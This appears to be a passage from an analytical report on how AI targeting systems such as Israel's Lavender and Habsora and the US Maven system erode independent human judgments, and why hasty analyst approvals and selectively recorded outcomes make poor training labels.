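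It is less clear that the army would have bombed less without Lavender. In the cabinet exchange that Ben Daniel recounts, Netanyahu responded to the shortage of approved targets by saying "I don't care about targets" and telling the chief of staff to bring down buildings. One of Abraham's sources called the junior operatives "garbage targets", but found bombing them more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises for deterrence. That officer saw the alternative to Lavender's list as a different kind of bombing, which comparing the error rates of analysts and machines would not account for.

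## How automation reduces the number of independent targeting decisions

The phrase "targeting decisions" can refer to a system's recommendations, analysts' approvals of those recommendations, or the independent decisions analysts still make without the system. Comparing analysts with the system requires independent decisions, and an army can run short of them even while it produces more targets.

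Suppose a unit has 100 analysts who together work 4,000 hours a week. Working up a target from raw evidence takes 40 hours. Reviewing a recommendation takes two hours, and the analysts approve 80 percent of what they review. They spend any remaining time on independent work.

| Per week | No system | First year with the system | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 0 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
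| Approvals | 0 | 800 | 1,520 |
| Hours spent on review | 0 | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| Independent decisions | 100 | 50 | 5 |

In this example, independent decisions fall by 95 percent even though every review is careful and nobody has lost a job, because reviews take up the staff's time. A commander who counts targets sees weekly output rise from 100 to 1,525 and has no reason to suspect that independent decisions are becoming scarce.

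### What the Israeli target figures count

Under the older Israeli process, the number of targets was close to the number of independent decisions. Officers incriminated each of a few dozen senior operatives separately, and similar rules applied to the whole target bank. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted.

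Aviv Kochavi, Israel's chief of staff until early 2023, gave the best-known figures on the increase in targets in a 2023 interview, Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but in the May 2021 fighting a new "machine" produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them. The Washington Post investigation attributes this increase to Habsora, but Kochavi did not name it. He was describing the Targeting Directorate, a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers who use AI, so the 100 a day includes their work.

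Other Israeli statements imply very different rates. JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* covers a November 2022 speech by Kochavi. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) draws on a briefing at the target bank's headquarters. A former senior officer gave The Jerusalem Post further figures in 2025.

| Statement | Earlier rate | Later rate | Implied increase |
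|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, 2022 | A year's targets | The same number in one or two months | 6 to 12 times |
| Kochavi, 2023 | 50 a year | 100 a day | 730 times |
| Headquarters briefing, 2023 | 10 in 10 days | About 100 in 10 days | 10 times |
| Former officer, 2025 | 50 to 100 a year | 400 on some days | 1,460 to 2,920 times |

The two largest increases compare a whole year with a busy day of war. Fighters reveal themselves when they fire rockets, so a day of war would yield more targets than a quiet one even without AI. The tenfold figure is the most useful of the four because it compares equal periods of work by the same unit and counts targets that the unit both found and approved. It starts from one target a day, which is about seven times Kochavi's 50 a year. The bank also held targets in Lebanon, which may explain the difference.

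Yoav's figure for May 2021, 200 new targets in ten days, is a fifth of Kochavi's rate. Yoav was speaking about digital methods in Unit 8200, one contributor to the targeting effort, and said only that these methods "helped produce" the targets. The Jerusalem Post and Israel Defense both reported 200 from his talk. The Washington Post gives 450, apparently from the same talk, and describes the 450 as targets the army hit. The published accounts don't explain the discrepancy.

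In 2021 the army probably still relied heavily on targets it had found earlier. It attacked about 1,500 targets in 11 days, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. If the Targeting Directorate produced 100 a day throughout and the army attacked half of them, the other 950 or so would have come from elsewhere. By November 2023, 90 percent of the targets hit through the combined work of AI and intelligence staff were being found and struck in real time, a senior intelligence official told The Jerusalem Post. That leaves much less time to build a case by hand.

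None of these figures shows how many targets analysts developed without the machine. The claim that this number fell rests on testimony, chiefly from Abraham's sources, who said that AI did most of the work of incriminating people once the list grew to tens of thousands. According to RUSI's more sceptical commentary on Habsora, it is more likely that the software finds patterns in the data and people still create the targets, and cross-checking would probably occupy many analysts and cancel some of the savings. Even so, an analyst who starts from a pattern the software has flagged is not making a fully independent decision, because the software has already influenced where she looks.

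### From linguists to engineers

By October 7, 2023, 60 percent of Unit 8200's staff held engineering and technology jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier, according to one source in the Washington Post investigation. Three sources said that Yossi Sariel and other leaders cut Arabic specialists, removed several commanders they considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. In his book, Sariel had predicted that technology could replace 80 percent of foreign-language analysts within five years.

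The share of engineers can double without the number of analysts falling. If the technical share rose from 30 to 60 percent while the unit grew by 75 percent, the number of other staff would stay the same. The reported cuts to Arabic specialists are better evidence of a loss, though no public source gives the size of the cuts.

The change was controversial inside the unit. Former commanders met to discuss what two sources called a "religious attitude toward AI". Two former senior commanders partly blamed the emphasis on technology for the failure to foresee the October 7 attack, because it had become harder for analysts to take a warning to the top. These judgments were made after a disaster by people who may have lost an internal argument, but they describe how junior analysts lost the ability to go over their bosses' heads with their own conclusions.

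An audit supports some of the critics' doubts. According to two sources, it found that a language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been. The investigation also reports that some Arabic tools misunderstood important slang. For example, Hamas operatives used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this use from references to the fruit. Auditors need officers who can read the same material and reach their own answer to compare with the software's, so cutting linguists also makes the next audit harder.

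Senior commanders did not learn whether the unit's recommendations came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one former official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew. If the underlying files were equally unclear, engineers could not reliably identify independent decisions to train on, even if there were many.

Once the war began, the army also required less human work on each target. Two sources said that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a recommendation from Lavender, and that it reduced this to one. About 300 soldiers staffed the target operation around the clock, and vetting took from three minutes to five hours.

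If a third of the 300 soldiers were on duty at any time, they worked a combined 2,400 hours a day. The army struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. Reviewing each target for five hours would have taken about 2,140 hours a day, so the pace alone does not prove that reviews were hasty. But reviews of that length would have left the soldiers only about 260 hours a day for all other work, including building any cases themselves.

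The unit seems to have noticed a shortage of Arabic-speaking analysts. It has tried to recruit more since October 7, some of them to evaluate its AI systems, according to Ynetnews' *'Man replaced by machine'*, which summarises the Washington Post's findings.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The American counterpart to Kochavi's figure is a reduction in staff. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, repeated the comparison and said the new team could even outperform the old cell.

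This does not mean that 99 percent of the human judgments disappeared. Without Maven, people have to collect images, pass files between offices, request permissions and match weapons to targets by hand, and much of that work produces no labels a model could learn from. The comparison is also between an exercise with practice targets and a war.

Probasco reports that the army's leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided these decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one, which is enough time to approve or reject a recommendation but not to investigate it.

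The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's models already produce too many detections for people to review most of them. Whitworth said the models produce millions a day. At ten seconds each, reviewing one million would take nearly 2,800 hours, or about 350 eight-hour shifts.

Some of the agency's intelligence products involve no approval either. Breaking Defense reported that the label marking them as machine-generated also shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the result. Where a machine did both, no human approved the product or made an independent decision. Whitworth made an exception for targeting, where he said a human may need to double-check the model. He also wants the agency's most experienced people to keep training and refining its models.

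The Pentagon has cut the staff who work on preventing and investigating civilian deaths. Their assessments could supply judgments that don't depend on the system that recommended a strike. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026), citing a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, says the staff fell from 40 people to nine by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. It calls this a cut of about two-thirds, but the drop is more than three-quarters. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying an investigation by The Economist, reports a 90 percent cut in staff who assess civilian harm. It adds that the team at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, shrank to a third of its former size, with the heaviest losses among planners and people inside strike cells. These figures probably cover different groups of staff.

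Both accounts attribute these cuts to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's preference for "lethality" over legal caution, so automation does not seem to have caused most of them. Thompson and colleagues say that the administration replaced human analysts with AI assessments, but not how many or in which jobs. The cuts left fewer people to make such judgments when the war with Iran began and an American strike hit a school in Minab.

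### Why the loss does not show at once

A model trained on years of targeting officers' work can go on imitating them after they have moved to other jobs and stopped producing labels. The former Israeli official who described the Targeting Directorate's approach to the Washington Post said the idea was to train AI "to imitate the work of the targeting officer".

Suppose an army has 5,000 reliable labels, and a fifth of them go out of date each year as the armed group changes its behavior. If analysts add 1,000 new labels a year, the number of current labels stays at 5,000. If the analysts stop adding labels, it falls to 4,000 after one year, 3,200 after two and about 2,050 after four. The army saves analysts' time immediately, but the first year's loss would be easy to miss because a model trained on 4,000 current labels may be almost as accurate as one trained on 5,000. In a war where people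 change phones constantly, labels probably go out of date faster than this.

Testing can hide the decline for longer if engineers keep scoring an unchanged model on the same old cases, because the result will stay the same however much the armed group has changed. A test on recent cases would reveal the problem, but somebody would have to judge those cases without the model's help. An army that has stopped making independent decisions therefore lacks the evidence that would show it needs to resume. RUSI's analyst argues that a model that learns nothing from strikes will repeat its original errors and may get worse as conditions move away from its training data.

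How quickly people notice an error depends on the kind of error. During the Maven exercises, soldiers saw that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it quickly. A soldier can look at the same image as the software and see that it missed a truck, but an officer has no comparable way to see that a membership score of 83 should have been 20.

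No published figures show that Lavender or Maven has lost accuracy because new labels ran short. This lack of evidence is hard to interpret because, given the delay, a system in early decline would look the same from outside as a healthy one.

### Freed time and purchased labels

Supporters of automation can reply that it frees analysts for harder cases. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a division of labour in which algorithms detect objects in bulk and analysts, who are better at interpreting context, get the information in minutes instead of hours.

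If the hypothetical unit with 1,900 recommendations a week cut each review from two hours to six minutes, reviews would take only 190 hours. The approvals would be weak evidence, but the remaining 3,810 hours would be enough for 95 independent decisions, nearly as many as before the system arrived, provided commanders used the saved time for them.

The Israeli evidence on how commanders used the time automation saved is mixed. According to The Jerusalem Post's 2023 article, the army used its new capacity for lower-level targets. If analysts investigated those targets themselves, they could have produced labels for the kind of person missing from the older lists. But an officer who defended Lavender told Abraham that junior suspects weren't worth the manpower. A source in the Targeting Directorate told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate",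 a measure that gives a 40-hour investigation no more credit than a six-minute approval.

If analysts handled only the hard cases, their decisions would be valuable for training, but engineers could not use them to measure how often the easy-looking recommendations are wrong. Engineers would also need independent decisions on some ordinary cases.

Militaries still pay people to label images. Project Maven had 150,000 hand-labelled images by December 2017, according to *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and the NGA's large labelling contract shows that demand has continued. For object recognition, this is a strong answer to the worry that the supply of human labels will shrink. A colleague can check the outline of a truck against the same picture, and the label will still be right in ten years.

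Judgments about whether a person belongs to an armed group are harder to check than judgments about what an object is, and they go out of date sooner. Two analysts may read the same file and disagree, and a correct answer may be wrong within months. Buildings, which Habsora recommends as targets, involve both kinds of judgment. A house is easy to identify, but determining whether fighters use it as a command post requires intelligence, and the answer can change overnight.

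The Washington Post describes an Israeli algorithm that engineers trained to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said Israel's tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. A contractor could outline the fabric in training images without knowing what it was for, but someone first had to discover that it indicated a buried rocket. If Hamas switched to another material, an analyst would have to work out what it was before contractors could outline it, and more outlines of the old fabric would not help.

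## Whether an analyst's approval counts as an independent label

An army whose analysts make few independent decisions still collects thousands of approvals, and engineers short of fresh labels could use those instead. Public debate about approvals is mostly about control. In September 2026, for example, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. But an approval is useful as a training label only if it adds information the model did not already contain.

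### What independence requires

A human's answer is independent of a machine's if, given the truth about a case, knowing the machine's answer doesn't help anyone predict the human's. With T for the truth, M for the machine's output and H for the human's answer, this means:

P(H | T, M) = P(H | T)

An independent analyst can still make mistakes. Suppose a system wrongly recommends 100 of 200 men as targets, and none of the 200 belongs to an armed group. If an analyst mistakes ten of the recommended men and ten of the others for members, her errors are unrelated to the system's. If she mistakes 40 of the recommended men and ten of the others for members, her labels partly repeat the system's errors.

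Hiding the model's output from the analyst makes her judgment more independent, but she may still repeat the model's mistakes if she reads the same phone records. An analyst who worked from an informant's report would be less likely to repeat them.

An analyst asked to approve a recommendation also knows what it is before she reads the evidence, and it probably affects how she reads. She begins with the chat group and the handsets because they produced the score. By the time she reaches the messages about family cars, she already has a suspect in mind.

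Even an analyst who reasons perfectly can fail the test. Suppose she reads the mechanic's whole file and finds that the evidence fits a member exactly as well as a non-member. She also knows that 80 percent of the system's recommendations are correct. She should conclude that he is a member with 80 percent probability. If her commanders accept that level of doubt, which the law may not, she approves.

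The analyst has not been careless, but her approval adds no information to the recommendation. An engineer who treated her approval as a second opinion would be counting the recommendation twice. Taking the score into account can improve her decision about the mechanic, but it also makes that decision a worse label.

### Twenty seconds or an independent examination

The officer called B. told Abraham that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage" and get through dozens a day. According to the sources, the army required only one check before bombing a suspected junior militant's house, which was that the suspect was male. B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. A woman on the list was probably a mistake by the machine, because the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks.

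The check on sex has a little value as a label, although B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Suppose that 20 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and that five of those 20 people are women. Removing the women raises the share of correct recommendations from 80 percent to 84 percent. The check can't distinguish fighters from civilians among the men who remain.

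The army's rules, by contrast, require an analyst to examine each target independently and an intelligence officer to approve it. Military spokesman Nadav Shoshani said a field commander must also approve it, according to Schrader (2024) in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*.

Elliott points out that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. The army described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate.

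In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) are more sceptical of the officers. They write that reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. For this they cite the Washington Post investigation, which puts vetting times at three minutes to five hours. But the same investigation, in a passage that Slashdot quotes, reports a soldier's account that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. A commander's decision to accept a certain error rate is also consistent with the 20-second reviews, and could explain why officers thought 20 seconds was enough.

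Even the process the IDF describes would not produce independent labels. In its account of Habsora, the analyst considers the system's suggestion and examines its validity "in light of the sources the suggestion is based on", adding other sources where relevant. She therefore knows the machine's answer and reads much of the same evidence. Her examination could save the life of someone the system had wrongly recommended as a target, but it is "independent" in the sense that she has to make up her own mind, which is a weaker condition than statistical independence.

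If the second officer sees both the recommendation and the analyst's agreement with it, his approval adds less than a second opinion normally would. Legal review has a similar limit, and there may have been little time for it. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war. Elliott guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at any one time, which would have left each of them roughly 17 minutes per target. Cox, the former military lawyer who criticised Elliott's article, replied that not every file needs a lawyer. Skipping some files would give the lawyers more time for the rest, but one fewer person would review the skipped files.

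If the software kept logs, they could settle much of the dispute. They could record when an officer opened each file, which documents and recordings he opened, what score and threshold applied, and when he approved or rejected the recommendation. The army would also need to release the orders in force each week, since officers may have followed the full procedure in one month and skipped it in another.

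The rejections would be especially informative. If officers approved nearly every man and rejected nearly every woman, B.'s description would be right, whatever the directives required. If they rejected a fair share of the men and gave reasons drawn from intercepted messages, the army's description would be closer to the truth. Review times alone could mislead, because an officer may leave a file open while doing something else. The best evidence would be a set of recommendations that later proved wrong, with a record of how many the reviewers had rejected.

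### How much an approval adds

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. A careful reviewer approves 760 of the correct ones (95 percent) and 40 of the wrong ones (20 percent). Of her 800 approvals, 95 percent are correct.

Suppose a hurried reviewer approves 900 of 1,000 files without reading them and reviews the other 100 as carefully as his colleague does. He makes 720 correct approvals and 180 wrong ones among the unread files, and 76 correct approvals and four wrong ones among the files he reads. Of his 980 approvals, 796 are correct, so his review raises confidence in a recommendation from 80 percent to about 81 percent.

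The same result follows from a general rule:

odds after approval = odds before × (approval rate for correct recommendations ÷ approval rate for wrong ones)

Before review, the odds that a recommendation is correct are 4 to 1. The careful reviewer approves 95 percent of correct recommendations and 20 percent of wrong ones, so his approval multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 20, or 4.75, and raises them to 19 to 1. The hurried reviewer approves 99.5 percent of correct recommendations and 92 percent of wrong ones, so his approval multiplies the odds by only 1.08 and raises them to about 4.3 to 1.

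| Reviewer | Approves correct recommendations | Approves wrong recommendations | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file carefully | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| Reads every file but leans on the machine | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Approves nine files in ten unread | 99.5% | 92% | 81% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Statisticians often measure the strength of evidence by the logarithm of this ratio, because the logarithms for separate pieces of evidence can be added. On that scale, one approval from the careful reviewer provides about as much evidence as 20 from the hurried reviewer. In a database that records only "approved", each approval would count the same.

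Haste reduces the reliability of rejections much less than that of approvals. The careful reviewer rejects 200 of the 1,000 recommendations, and 160 of those are wrong. The hurried reviewer rejects only 20, but 16 of them are wrong, which is also 80 percent. His rejections are as reliable as hers because he has to read a file before he finds a reason to reject it, but the army gets only a tenth as many of them.

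An engineer who had only the approvals could not tell whether a high approval rate came from a lazy officer or from an excellent list of recommendations. To measure how often the officer approves wrong recommendations, somebody has to establish independently which recommendations were wrong.

### What people do with wrong suggestions

No public experiment has measured that rate for officers using Lavender or Maven. Research in hospitals and on survey participants and data labelers gives some idea of how much a suggestion can influence a reviewer.

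*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) comes closest to testing the definition of independence directly. Nine readers assessed brain scans from 20 cases twice, once with AI findings and once without. In some cases the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23 percent when they saw the false finding. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60 to 47 percent. For very experienced readers it was 63 percent both times.

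Even without AI, the very experienced readers wrongly suspected something in over a third of these scans. But by this measure the false findings did not change their answers, so a reader's judgment can stay independent after seeing a suggestion. Thirty readings per group in each condition are too few to show that experienced readers are immune to false suggestions.

A larger experiment on mammograms found that experience gave less protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to sort breast scans into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The suggestions were correct for the first ten, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

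| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the scan in front of them and the training to read it, but the most experienced group's accuracy still fell by more than 33 percentage points when the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to the review, the AI was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to hospital practice. The error rate was also high, with 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong.

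A more accurate system could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits B.'s account of officers who stopped checking after the machine had mostly been right.

Two experiments used a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice, which the researchers had randomly made right or wrong, and could change their answer.

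Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time, and some of these changes were correct because some of the advice was right. People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers in response to AI advice, at about 25 percent, compared with 20 percent of those with the least background and 16 percent of those with the most. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly followed AI advice less often than those who had got them all wrong.

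Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When AI advice was wrong on one of the easier aircraft, cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18 percent for the others. This is good evidence that future officers do not simply do what a machine suggests. The cadets were more likely to switch when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human analyst.

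The experiment seems to show an even stronger tendency in the other direction. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, and the public did so in 45 percent. These figures may exaggerate how stubborn people were. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But it counts 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions, or about 524). If the count includes rounds where the cadet and the AI already agreed, many of the "rejections" were people keeping a first answer that was already correct.

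Another reason the cadets resisted wrong advice may be that they committed to an answer before any advice appeared. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw the suggestion while they were deciding. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to this order alone, but a target-recommendation system normally works like the mammogram experiment. In Maven, for example, the yellow box is already on the screen when the user looks at the truck.

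Research on data labelling shows that people can take their time and still repeat a model's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about vaccine decisions. Five people read each excerpt and picked the themes that applied. Some worked unaided, and others saw a language model's suggested labels.

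A majority of the five annotators chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels when they couldn't see them, and 81 to 87 percent when they could, depending on how the screen displayed them. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8 percent to 38 percent when the screen highlighted the model's labels in advance.

These annotators do not appear to have been rubber-stamping the suggestions. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each label question with GPT-4's help and 54 seconds without it, though some of the extra time may have gone on a question about how useful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the unaided group and felt more confident. The experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse, because the themes were open to interpretation and the suggestions may sometimes have been improvements. But it does show that agreement among five people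 is much weaker evidence when they have all seen the same suggestion. An analyst and a second officer who have seen the same Lavender score are in a similar position.

The assisted labels also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators' labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels were the same both times. If an army used analysts' approvals as its reference standard, its targeting system's measured accuracy could rise in the same way without the system improving.

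In all these experiments, people were free to disagree with the machine and had no commander demanding more targets. Abraham's sources said they were essentially asked to treat Lavender's output as an order. An officer who follows such an instruction isn't showing automation bias, because his superiors decided that he shouldn't check. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures requiring too much trust in an algorithm could do harm even if no individual is biased. Their low figure for the cadets is therefore weak evidence of how often officers under that instruction would approve a wrong recommendation.

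### Which responses could serve as labels

An approval is the least informative decision a reviewer can record. A rejection shows that the reviewer gave something in the file more weight than the recommendation. In the worked example, the careful reviewer is 16 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one. Rejections would be especially useful to engineers who train on a list of known members, because that list contains no confirmed non-members.

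The reason for the rejection has to concern the person's identity, which rules out refusals like the commander's decision to spare the mechanic's house. People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

An edit gives more detail than a plain rejection. An analyst who changes the recorded owner of a phone from a Hamas member to his brother has corrected one fact, probably after looking at evidence. Engineers could use that correction as a label for the phone's ownership. They shouldn't assume that the analyst checked the address and the chat groups just because she left them unchanged.

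Written reasons help show how a reviewer used the machine. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) recorded why trainee radiologists revised their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, the reasons were fairly evenly divided among three kinds: the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed, they trusted it more than their own first judgment, or the reason was different or unclear. When they changed only their stated confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI.

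If an AI prompts a trainee to look again and she finds a missed lump, she has produced a useful label. She adds nothing if she only becomes more confident because the AI agreed. The same distinction would apply to an analyst's note. "Informant places him at a training camp" refers to evidence the model may never have had, whereas "matches the profile" only restates the score. By this standard, the army's reported decision to require one piece of human-derived intelligence instead of two for each Lavender recommendation made the approvals worse as labels as well as less safe.

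Requiring reasons for only one answer can bias reviewers toward the other. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check suggested greenhouse-gas figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag the error. Bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it, so the choice of reviewer also affects the labels.

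A targeting form that required a paragraph for each rejection but only a click for each approval would have the same fault. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the incentive to approve, but it would slow everyone down.

Review time is useful mainly for ruling out approvals as independent labels. An analyst who approves a target in 20 seconds cannot have read the man's intercepted messages. A short review can still be sound if the evidence is quick to take in. The cadets identified aircraft in ten seconds or less because all the evidence was visible in one picture. A long review is not strong evidence of independence by itself, since the annotators who took longest still followed the model closely.

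AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers spent less time looking at cancers that the AI had failed to flag. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 percent. A log of which documents an analyst opened could serve a similar purpose to the record of viewing time, though it would not show whether she understood the documents.

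The most useful change is to record the analyst's answer before she sees the machine's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages, hid the model's output until annotators had made their first judgments. It then used the model to find things they had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which belonged under the label "vegetarian". An army could likewise keep the analyst's first answer as a label and use her revised answer for the targeting decision.

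An analyst's approval is not an independent label if the system recommended every file in her queue. Even with the score hidden, she would know the system had recommended a person because the file had reached her. To make the review blind, the queue would also have to include files on people the system had not recommended.

The weights below are judgments based on this evidence, because nobody has published measured values for targeting. Full weight means engineers treat the analyst's answer like any other independent decision.

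| Response | Possible use as a label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, given without knowing the output | Member or non-member | Full |
| Rejection with a reason about identity | Non-member | High |
| Edit supported by evidence | The corrected fact only | High |
| Approval citing evidence the model did not use | Member | Partial |
| Approval based on the model's own evidence | Member, weakly | Low |
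| Approval within seconds, or with the file unread | None | Zero |

Engineers could set the partial and low weights by measuring how often officers give each kind of approval to recommendations known to be wrong. Even a small weight would be unsafe for hasty approvals, because their errors tend to fall on the same kinds of people. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research showing that mistakes are more systematic when annotators correct a machine's labels than when they work alone. If officers hastily approved 1,000 rescue workers as targets and engineers gave each approval a tenth of full weight, the next model would still learn from the equivalent of 100 careful decisions that rescue workers are fighters.

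## The errors that the loop never records

Weighting approvals by how carefully analysts reached them helps only with people whose files reached an analyst. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this gap using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for a hearing only if the judge releases him, so engineers who train or test a risk model on court records see outcomes only for released defendants. These outcomes are selective labels, meaning labels that exist only for cases that an earlier decision selected.

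Targeting is a harder case than bail because releasing a defendant at least reveals how he behaves, while neither striking a person nor leaving him alone reliably reveals whether he is a fighter. If the mechanic scores 60 and the threshold is 80, nobody opens his file, and the army learns whether he is a fighter only if he turns up in other intelligence or in battle. If he scores 83 and the army kills him, it can no longer question him to find out.

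Doctors have a similar problem, since they give the definitive test for a disease mostly to patients who already seem likely to have it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting heart disease, notes that medical researchers have long studied the resulting errors as "verification bias". The invented town described earlier shows how large the bias can be. At a threshold of 80, the system recommended 120 of the 200 members. If ten of the 80 men it missed later turn up among prisoners, the army knows of 130 members, of whom the system found 120. Recall then appears to be 92 percent, when it is 60 percent.

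Statistical methods can sometimes fill such gaps. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a single answer rather than a range under two assumptions. Among people with the same recorded features, those whose outcomes are known must resemble those whose outcomes are unknown, and every kind of person must have some chance of selection. A threshold breaks the second assumption because nobody below it has any chance of review. In the town, the 9,850 people below the threshold could in principle include no members or all be members, so from the records alone, recall could be anywhere between 1 and 100 percent.

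Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using differences between judges. Lenient judges release many defendants, so their records show outcomes for people whom stricter judges would have jailed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods that researchers have tried in a real criminal justice setting. An army could compare strict and lenient targeting officers in the same way, but only if it later learned the truth about the people the officers disagreed on.

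### A phone passed to a son or brother

Shared phones, which B. said caused most of Lavender's mistakes, show how an error can go unrecorded. Another of Abraham's sources said people in Gaza gave their phones "to a friend or a wife", or lost them, and that no automatic system could reliably determine whose number was whose. Lavender also sometimes flagged people using a device that had once belonged to a Hamas operative. The male-only check would catch a phone passed to a wife but not one passed to a son or brother. According to the sources, the army knew its minimal supervision would miss these faults.

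The phone's location is also uncertain. Human Rights Watch argues in *Gaza: Israeli Military’s Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm* that phone location data is not accurate enough for military decisions, especially after so much damage to Gaza's communications network.

No public source documents a shared-phone case entering a training set, so the following sequence is an inference. A Hamas member gives his phone to his 19-year-old brother, but the army's software still links the number to the member. An officer hears a man's voice and approves the target. Tracking software reports that the phone is at the family home, and the air force bombs the house. Video shows that the building has collapsed, and the phone stops transmitting. An analyst could reasonably record the member as dead.

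Each entry looks correct by itself. The member did belong to Hamas, and the house was his family's. But his label is attached to several weeks of his brother's phone calls. If engineers add the case to the training data as a confirmed operative, the next model will learn that a young man who calls his classmates every evening resembles a fighter.

The army could still discover this mistake, because the real member is alive and may start using another phone. If Lavender had instead mistaken a rescue worker for a fighter because of calls on his own phone, no surviving target would turn up to expose the error. B. could count only the mistakes that somebody had noticed, so shared phones may seem more common among Lavender's mistakes than they are.

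### How the army classified the dead

A record of who died could correct some of these errors if the people compiling it did not assume that everyone killed was a fighter. Early in the Gaza war, many of them apparently made that assumption. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, quotes an official security source who said the count had relied "on commanders saying 'I killed five terrorists.'" By late 2024, the army's Southern Command had tallied about 17,000 militants killed, without a list of names.

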